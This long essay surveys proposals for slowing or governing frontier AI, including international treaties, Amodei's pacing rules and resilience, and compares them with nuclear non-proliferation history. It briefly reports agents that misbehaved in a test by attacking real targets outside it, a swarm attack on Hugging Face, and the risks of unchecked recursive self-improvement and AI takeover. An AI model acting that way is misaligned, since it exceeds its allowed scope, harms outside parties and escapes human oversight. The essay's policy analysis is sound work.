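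A member that suspected a secret project could request an inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could make up to 20 of these visits to a country each year. But the council would have to approve each visit unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues also rely on the two countries' intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

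Countries that refused to join would lose access to chips and could face sanctions. If there was credible evidence that a country was working towards superintelligence anyway, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

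Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to sign such an agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that the United States and China start with smaller steps, such as tracking chips within their own borders, setting up secure communication channels and notifying each other of major training runs.

Governments that preferred a safety standard to a ban could keep the chip tracking and change what developers must do to get permission. Developers would have less reason to cheat than under a ban, but verification would be harder in one respect. An inspector can count operations, but has to use judgement to decide whether a developer has tested a model properly.

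### Why one country's slowdown might be too short

A country can slow down alone only until its lead runs out, unless it is willing to fall behind. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They thought that if both countries paused, without enforcement elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

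The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, reached a similar conclusion. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Larsen, one of the group's researchers, said development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

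On 1 December, the day after Amodei published proposals that relied mainly on domestic rules, the group's Eli Lifland explained how its plans fit together. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) argued that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China would last. Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then to negotiate either Plan A or the MIRI agreement, which he calls Plan S. If China insisted on racing, the United States would switch to Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing while trying to slow China down.

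Lifland also estimated how much time a domestic rule might gain, using Amodei's suggestion that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. In the AI Futures Project's model, this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate is very uncertain, but the disagreement is mostly about how long safety work will take. A modest lead and a few domestic rules might be enough if researchers need only one extra year, but an international agreement is hard to avoid if they need ten.

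Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A lets computing power keep growing. It holds back improvements in algorithms instead, partly because large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in a form people can't follow. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that the extra chips would make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one would be 25 times faster than without the deal if it began in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it began in 2040.

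To deter cheating, each country would leave its data centres exposed to the other. The United States would put almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular coded messages from the other. Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return, and it might already have copied its best models elsewhere.

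A third leading power would make enforcement harder. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within China's reach and some within America's, so neither country could disable all of them without the other's help. The number of countries at the frontier would then affect enforcement, even if the number of companies didn't.

A deal also has to settle who stays ahead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A would let Chinese companies catch up, which Washington might never accept, while Beijing would regard a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better inspections would not resolve this, because in the compliance condition they raise the chance of detection but don't change what a country would lose by giving up its lead.

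### The technologies nobody built

People who believe in enforcement also think that the pessimists' historical examples are a biased sample. Histories of technology are mostly about things that people built. When someone decides against building a dangerous machine, there may be no accident or scandal to write about. Four reckless projects out of five chances to build something dangerous would be damning, but four out of 50 would be much less so.

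Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected cases in which people avoided or greatly slowed valuable technologies because of safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists in many countries have largely avoided cloning people or altering their inherited genes, without any explicit agreement between those countries. Her other examples include geoengineering, fracking and the development of recreational drugs. AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, has tried to collect more cases of technologies that people had strong incentives to pursue but didn't.

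Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

Restraint also doesn't always require a treaty. Grace notes that almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody would benefit from it. If developers came to believe that a certain kind of AI would probably kill them, they would have no more reason to build it than to eat sand. The pessimists' premise that each developer gains by cutting safety would then no longer hold, though only for developers who were convinced of the danger.

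Grace's examples are good evidence that technologies are not inevitable, but weaker evidence that governments can enforce a universal standard. She chose her cases too, and in many of them some countries delayed a technology while others went ahead. France banned fracking, for example, while American companies did it on a huge scale. Human cloning is closer to worldwide restraint, but it has little commercial value compared with AI. Companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres for AI this year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

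A list of failures also leaves out agreements that worked. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements, though weaker, earlier systems had missed secret facilities.

The eradication of smallpox shows that countries can complete a weakest-link task, which fails if any one country fails. A single remaining outbreak could have spread the disease again, but health workers eliminated it from every country, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. However, governments had little to gain by keeping smallpox, while an AI developer may have a lot to gain by cheating on a safety standard.

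### Surveillance and concentrated power

Critics object that governments would need intrusive powers to enforce such an agreement, and several called Plan A's chip tracking a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects that comparison. The critics are probably exaggerating if governments would track only chips. Very few individuals own 16 H100s, so most of the burden would fall on companies, universities and governments.

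Restricting research is more intrusive. Under the MIRI draft, officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in their organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. But some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and it is unclear how many of them governments would need to watch. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, From the New World's critique of similar proposals, accepts that governments could limit hardware without severely overriding individual rights, but objects to the surveillance that limits on research would require.

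Scher and colleagues dislike these restrictions too. They argue that without them, algorithms would keep improving until an ordinary computer could train a dangerous model, and governments would then have to monitor everyone's computers or give up. If that is right, watching a few thousand researchers now may be the less intrusive choice.

The agreement would also concentrate power in the governments of the United States and China. Other members could suggest amendments, but only the Executive Council could adopt them. Unless the council admitted more countries, members such as India or Brazil would have to follow limits that only the United States and China could change, and would need permission from those two governments to buy chips. A government that knew the location of every large cluster and the employer of every leading researcher could also use this information against its domestic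 opponents.

Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement would be worse, because a private company would then probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. They also think narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight would make abuse less likely. This reply is strongest for readers who think a company could control a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues themselves doubt. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away could reasonably object to giving governments these powers now.

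Plan A relies more on openness and would require companies to publish their algorithms. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that greater transparency would help prevent a few people from gaining too much power. But transparency would also help China catch up. Forethought fears that if the deal then collapsed, China would be more likely to win the race, which could leave one dictator in control of the world. Even so, Forethought thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase this danger.

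### Enforcement by force

The threat to attack data centres could itself start a war. Members of the MIRI agreement would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but that promise would not bind countries that never joined. Intelligence agencies could also mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret superintelligence project.

Scher and colleagues argue that frightened governments would use force anyway, and that an explicit rule would make the threat of force clearer and limit how governments used it. Under the rule, an attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and why, and stop once the danger had passed. It could not occupy territory permanently, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

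Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Threatening Russia, or China after a withdrawal, would be much more dangerous and therefore much less believable. They acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

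Military force is also a poor way to enforce an ordinary safety standard. A government might risk war to prevent human extinction, but it is unlikely to do so because a foreign company skipped a test. For most breaches, cutting off the supply of chips is the only severe penalty that governments would plausibly impose.

### Whether the chokepoints would last

Withholding chips will remain a useful penalty only while chips are scarce and developers need many of them. China already makes some notable AI chips, and governments can't easily take back chips they have let companies sell. Data centres may also spread to more countries. The Carnegie Endowment reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but calls that lead fragile because China and the Gulf states are trying to attract or build more.

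Better algorithms could be a bigger problem. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter predicted that researchers would probably discover and publish a method for training superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress helps only developers with a lot of computing power. Chip controls could work for many years if the second commenter is right, but if the first is right, many more people could build dangerous AI without passing through any chokepoint, and the number of developers would matter again.

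Scher and colleagues want governments to act early because every year of delay puts more chips into circulation and reduces the number a developer needs. MIRI thinks that a crisis, a near miss, public pressure or a better understanding of the dangers among policymakers could prompt governments to agree. But if governments wait for a crisis, the chips could be much harder to control by then.

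## The case that a standard need not cover everyone

A standard that binds most developers may be worth having even if some stay beyond every government's reach. Two nearly opposite arguments support accepting incomplete coverage. Amodei thinks the leading developers are far enough ahead that limits on them alone would provide useful time, though his plan fails if followers catch up too soon. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think dangerous capabilities will spread within months whatever governments do, and that society should concentrate on its defences. Their approach fails if a single disaster does irreparable damage.

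### Amodei's plan

When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could barely act as agents, so researchers could learn little from them about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that another year or two of this work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He has also become more alarmed. In September he feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

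His September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances without checks. Governments help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
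3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators matter most, because no company can rely on a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can check it.

Amodei also expects some good practices to spread without a rule, through what he calls a "race to the top". A company publishes its safety methods and others adopt them, or it publishes an analysis of its risks and the public gets better at judging the whole industry. Recruits help too, because he asks them to tell the companies they turned down what attracted them to Anthropic. He admits that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

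Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a poor trade-off because Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks even Anthropic's own safety practices are "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some applicants praise whatever they think Anthropic wants them to praise, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts recruits. The more important limit for coverage is that the race to the top works on companies that compete for the same staff, customers and press. A military laboratory or a company in another country may not care what Anthropic's applicants say.

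### The five principles

Amodei's November essay proposes laws that would turn some of this into obligations. Lifland quotes most of the details:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks every time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models too.
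- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on AI that improves AI.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Lifland understands Amodei to favour blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research.

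Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the model poses an unacceptable risk to the public.

The speed limit, the newest idea, is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds another, without any human understanding what is happening. He doesn't want to stop companies from using AI to make their chips' calculations more efficient or to write code that filters data, as they have for years. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would give people time to study each big improvement before it led to the next, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The speed limit depends heavily on the embedded evaluators because outsiders can't tell which model a company's researchers are using.

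### How much time a lead can buy

All of this assumes that followers stay far enough behind. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) identifies the crucial step in Amodei's September essay as the claim that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leaders are nine months ahead of the nearest follower. They stop improving their models for six months to work on safety, while the follower carries on at its usual pace. When the leaders start again, they still have three months to put better defences in place before the follower reaches the level at which they stopped.

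If the lead is only four months, the follower reaches that level two months before the safety work is finished. The leaders can stop with two-thirds of the work done, or finish it and fall two months behind. If they keep a three-month margin, they have only one month for extra safety work. With that margin, shrinking the lead by a little over half cuts the time for safety work by five-sixths.

The follower's speed matters as much as the size of the lead:

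| Lead at the start | Time spent on safety | Follower's pace meanwhile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 6 months | Normal | Leaders 3 months ahead |
| 4 months | 6 months | Normal | Leaders 2 months behind |
| 4 months | 1 month | Normal | Leaders 3 months ahead |
| 4 months | 6 months | Two-thirds of normal | Level |
| 9 months | 6 months | Double | Leaders 3 months behind |

A follower that mostly copies the leaders will slow down when they do, so a short lead lasts longer. But a follower that begins using AI to speed up its own research could close a nine-month gap in four and a half months.

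Each delay also shortens the leaders' lead. After the six-month delay in the first row, they have three months left for the next dangerous capability, unless they widen the gap again. This is one reason to combine pacing with export controls, as Amodei does. Anthropic's *2028 AI Leadership* calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and argues that democracies, which have far more of it, mainly need to avoid wasting their advantage.

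Even a nine-month lead is too short to allow the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. He needs a longer lead, slower followers or an agreement with China, so his third step is less optional than it looks. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, shares Friedman's doubt that Beijing would accept a deal that kept it permanently in second place. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, are more hopeful. Singer thinks China's rejection of pacing reflects current rivalry and could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

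Bauschard also asks what kind of lead is meant. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots in its factories, and the best model may be overtaken within a month. For Amodei's purposes, the relevant lead is in the abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and it might be much shorter than the general lead. A follower could be a year behind in scientific research but only weeks behind in hacking. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead could be dangerous in itself, because Beijing might act against Taiwan or American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

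The leaders also have to comply themselves. Leicht points out that the companies haven't agreed on what they would limit, which could be their models' capabilities, their computing power or the share of it they spend on new systems. Binding five leaders is easier than binding 50 developers, but he warns that if one major developer defected, almost as much risk would remain.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues against treating democracies as the natural boundary, since risks this large would affect everyone. It calls for the United Nations to begin work on verification before the next big leap in capability, and for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set testing standards. A broader body would have more legitimacy but would probably be slower, which is a serious drawback for a plan that depends on a lead of a few months.

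### Whether a short slowdown is enough

Lifland supports the first three principles but would make the waiting period longer. He expects safety research to take many years and doubts that having AI do much of it would bring a solution within a year or two.

In his group's model, the length of a required wait is a poor guide to the delay it achieves. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about three and a half to five months later. Postponing one big training run by six weeks would gain only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low, and both estimates are very uncertain. Still, they suggest that a slowdown has to restrain research itself to gain much time.

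Mowshowitz is less worried about China. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to restrain China. But he doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution can make superintelligence safe. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones, but thinks Amodei asserts without argument that this will continue.

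Amodei's reasoning suggests a partial reply, which is that a modest slowdown would help researchers find out whether they need one extra year or ten. They can't know this in advance if they learn most from models that already misbehave. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but that would not stop the companies behind it. If researchers turned out to need ten years, the leading developers would learn this after using up most of their lead, so it would be safer to start negotiating a wider agreement before then.

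### Companies that write their own rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks he shouldn't be designing the rules. In Karpf's view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, whereas an evaluator invited by a company has no such power.

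Money makes this worse. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs paying around $400,000. If evaluators earn far less than the company employees they work beside, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, the money may come from people with a stake in it. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) are similarly suspicious of the industry's motives and call its request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

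Amodei's November essay meets some of the objections Karpf raised in September. Evaluators would be compulsory, government agencies or their licensees would carry out tests, and the government could block a model. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and obeying it would not protect a company from being sued for negligence. Karpf also complained that Amodei wants the government to require only what Anthropic already does, but the proposed wait is at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

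Karpf's point about salaries still stands, but a government could address it by paying the evaluators itself from a levy on the companies, and by making evaluators wait before taking a job with a company they had inspected. His larger point is that until a legislature acts, Anthropic is keeping a rule it can drop, and a voluntary rule is most likely to break when the company's lead is shrinking.

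### Preparing for dangerous AI to spread

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone should rely on a lead. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI resembles electricity and other general-purpose technologies that changed the world over decades as people and organisations adapted to them. In their view, "nonproliferation" policies such as chip export controls, licences to build models and bans on open-weight models will fail because the knowledge is already widespread, the cost of training is trivial for a large state, and better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering that cost.

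They also think nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If a few companies supply everyone's AI, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, much as computer worms spread easily when most computers ran Microsoft Windows. And a society that depends on keeping models secret will be badly prepared when someone steals or leaks one.

In a second essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. People who want to govern AI through the chip supply would dispute the second claim. But the essay is mostly about misuse, and a person who misuses a model doesn't have to train it. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open-weight models and online access keep the public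 at most a few months behind the best models. Chip controls might therefore stop a country from training a new frontier model but do little to prevent criminals from using existing ones.

One alternative to a standard that covers every developer is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and recover from it. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and can track dangerous materials, whichever model the attacker has used. In cybersecurity, freely available tools have for years found software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders have used them too, and have had the advantage of better access to their own systems.

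These defences work even if no AI developer complies with any standard, which makes them attractive if the number of developers is growing. But they move the compliance problem to DNA companies, hospitals, schools and electricity suppliers, which far outnumber frontier developers. The consequences of one failure are usually smaller, as when a hospital neglects its software and endangers its own patients, but a DNA company that skips screening can endanger everyone.

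Resilience can still include safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, mandatory reporting of serious incidents and whistleblower protection, all of which they expect to help however AI develops. They object to rules that decide who may build or publish a model. In their second essay, they accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. So on their view a few months' delay is also useful, but for repairing software rather than solving alignment.

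Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, while launching a new research organisation. The title refers to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many AI executives take the potential seriously but give little weight to the obstacles. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing AI down because they also expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. People who want to protect existing institutions from AI take the obstacles seriously but give little weight to the potential. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to change more slowly, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's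 risks.

Kapoor and colleagues call AI a "normal technology", but they take self-improving AI seriously and plan to keep testing for it. They argue that AI has improved much faster at tasks with easily checked answers than at open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced. Amodei reads the recent evidence differently. He says progress has been drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI has become better at building AI. If he is right, defenders will have less time than Kapoor and colleagues expect.

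Defences are also already behind. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, found that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience is neglected because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, none of which the US government is good at providing, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. Money may be becoming less of an obstacle. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reported that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience".

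### When one accident is irreversible

Resilience works by absorbing damage and learning from it, so it offers little protection against a disaster that leaves nobody able to recover. The chance that defences always hold falls with each attempt to cause such a disaster, just as the chance of universal compliance falls with each added developer. If defences stop 99% of attempts, the chance of surviving 100 independent attempts is about 37%. More developers and users probably mean more attempts, so the number of developers still matters.

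Narayanan and Kapoor first reply that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, although it was either going to hit or going to miss. The comparison is imperfect because astronomers could expect to track the asteroid for years before any impact, while the decisive evidence about a superintelligence might arrive together with the disaster.

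They also argue that a dangerously misaligned system would fail low-stakes tests long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The attack on Hugging Face partly fits this argument, because the agents misbehaved during a test and did little damage. But they attacked real targets outside the test, so the testing was itself dangerous.

A better reply is that nonproliferation can also fail irreversibly. Governments might spend a decade keeping models scarce, only for a cheap training method to make them widely available. The more hospitals and laboratories they had neglected by then, the greater the damage would be. This is a strong argument for building defences whatever else governments do. It is a weaker argument against limits on developers, since a government can screen DNA orders and license AI models at the same time.

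The two approaches conflict over only a few policies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that encouraging open-weight releases and spreading authority among competing regulators would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. That is possible with regulators, which a government can reorganise, but not with model weights that have already been released.

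## Did more nuclear-capable states mean less restraint?

Some of the most reckless building of nuclear weapons happened in the late 1940s, when only one or two states could make a bomb. If restraint weakens as more builders become able to act, states should have shown the most restraint in those years.

### Two rivals and no agreement

In mid-1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspectors could not reliably police nuclear plants run by national governments, so it proposed that an international authority control the dangerous ones. Bernard Baruch took a tougher version to the United Nations in June. Under the Baruch Plan, the authority would control everything from uranium mining onwards, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke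 the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. It feared that the plan would preserve the American monopoly, because American scientists would still know how to build a bomb while Soviet scientists would have to stop learning how. In December it declined to endorse the plan. A deal mainly required two governments to agree, and it failed because the Soviet Union, which was behind, thought it had too much to lose.

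The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October, the General Advisory Committee, scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered whether to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it. Six thought the United States should never build one, because such a weapon might be used for genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting every country to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a rival's test, so the pledge could work without inspectors.

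In January 1950, President Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb. He reportedly asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and went ahead when they said yes. In 1952 the United States tested a device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and by 1955 the Soviet Union had tested a weapon of similar design. Andrei Sakharov, who helped create the Soviet weapon, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. He may have been right, but his view was never tested because Truman never pledged restraint.

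The world's arsenals grew to about 70,000 nuclear warheads by 1986, and the United States and the Soviet Union owned all but about a thousand of them. Most of the danger came from the rivalry between these two countries rather than from states that acquired weapons later.

### The spread that Kennedy feared

In March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. There were six in 1970 and seven in 1975, counting India, which tested a device in 1974. There are nine today.

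Kennedy was describing what might happen "unless we are successful" in the test-ban talks, though people often cite his warning as a failed prediction. The treaty that followed in August 1963 still allowed underground tests, and France and China refused to sign it, so it can't explain much of the difference between his warning and the outcome by itself. Experts also remained pessimistic after the treaty. After India's test in 1974, the CIA thought ten more countries had both the potential and a motive to build a bomb, according to an essay on the history site Bunk. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea went on to build one.

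Many more governments have considered nuclear weapons than have acquired them. Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Fourteen went no further. The other 17 launched a programme, but only ten of them acquired deliverable weapons. Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea, Brazil and Libya are among the 21 that stopped before that point.

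Technical ability also spread further than weapons did. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries developed the ability to make bomb material, though not all of them are among Bleek's 31. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Brazil enrich uranium today without having bombs.

Proliferation slowed as the technology became much easier to obtain, which is even harder for the pessimists to explain. Seven states built a nuclear explosive in the 29 years up to 1974, and only three more have done so in the 52 years since. This may be partly because the states that most wanted a bomb got one first. But South Korea and Taiwan wanted one badly enough to start work in secret, so a lack of interest can't fully explain the slowdown.

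### How governments limited the spread

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is an unequal bargain. The five states that tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons, but they promise not to help others acquire them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members must forgo the bomb and accept inspections, and in return they can get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Baker finds that non-proliferation treaties commit all but ten states to not acquiring nuclear weapons. The exceptions are the five recognised nuclear powers and five countries that belong to no such treaty.

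The inspections, known as safeguards, work somewhat like a financial audit. A state declares all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors measure it, seal it, monitor it with cameras, and check that none is missing. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb.

An audit of declared material can easily miss a secret plant. Iraq ran a hidden weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, and by then Iraq had come close to building a bomb. Baker recounts that governments strengthened the system in response. Under a newer type of agreement called an Additional Protocol, inspectors can more easily visit sites that a state has not declared as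 nuclear facilities, often after a tip from a national intelligence agency.

The most sensitive plants are those that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing). Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235. A typical power reactor needs 3–5% and a bomb usually about 90%, but most of the enrichment effort goes into the early stages, so a country that can enrich its own reactor fuel can already do most of the work of making uranium for a bomb. The treaty does not prohibit either kind of plant. Exporting countries tried to close this gap in the mid-1970s by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will sell and under what conditions. Under American pressure, France cancelled sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

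A state that feels safe has less reason to want a bomb. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, and it could threaten to withdraw that protection if they sought one. In the mid-1970s it warned South Korea that the country's weapons programme put the whole alliance at risk. Taiwan gave up its own programme under similar pressure, and had to do so again in 1988 after a senior scientist who had been informing the CIA defected.

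The guarantees reduced what a country lost by not having a bomb, inspectors and spies made cheating easier to detect, and suppliers and allies could penalise it. All three terms of the compliance condition moved in favour of compliance even as the number of capable states grew.

Researchers disagree about whether it was a mistake to help other countries with peaceful nuclear technology. *Spreading Temptation*, which examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, found that such help, even training scientists, made countries more likely to pursue a bomb and eventually to acquire one. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) agrees that energy programmes add technical ability, but argues that they also draw attention to any secret weapons work and make sanctions more painful, because a country with reactors depends more on foreign suppliers.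 Those restraints exist largely because governments feared that nuclear energy would spread the bomb, so that fear may have helped to prevent the spread.

### States that built the bomb anyway

Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. France secretly helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona from the late 1950s. American scientists visited the site in the 1960s, but Israel hid the reprocessing plant from them. Israel had a bomb by 1967. In 1969, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reportedly agreed that Israel would neither test nor announce its weapons and that the United States would stop asking about them.

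India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. It had promised both countries that it would use them only for peaceful purposes, so it called the test a peaceful explosion. The United States imposed sanctions after India tested weapons openly in 1998, but lifted most of them within a few years. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters had founded in response to India's first test, exempted India from its main restriction on nuclear trade.

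Pakistan's nuclear programme depended on A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He went home in 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of firms that made the parts. American officials knew a good deal about the programme and cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979. They restored the aid after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, because they needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

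Khan then became a supplier. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and gave Libya a bomb design. A factory in Malaysia made parts, and traders shipped them through Dubai. In October 2003 American and allied officials diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which renounced its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in early 2004, and President Musharraf pardoned him almost at once.

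The Khan network is the pessimists' best nuclear example. A new nuclear state produced a supplier who ignored the older suppliers' rules, and export controls did little to stop companies in countries that had almost no such controls. But stolen designs did not guarantee a weapon. Libya never assembled a working enrichment plant, and North Korea made its first bombs from plutonium produced in its own reactor.

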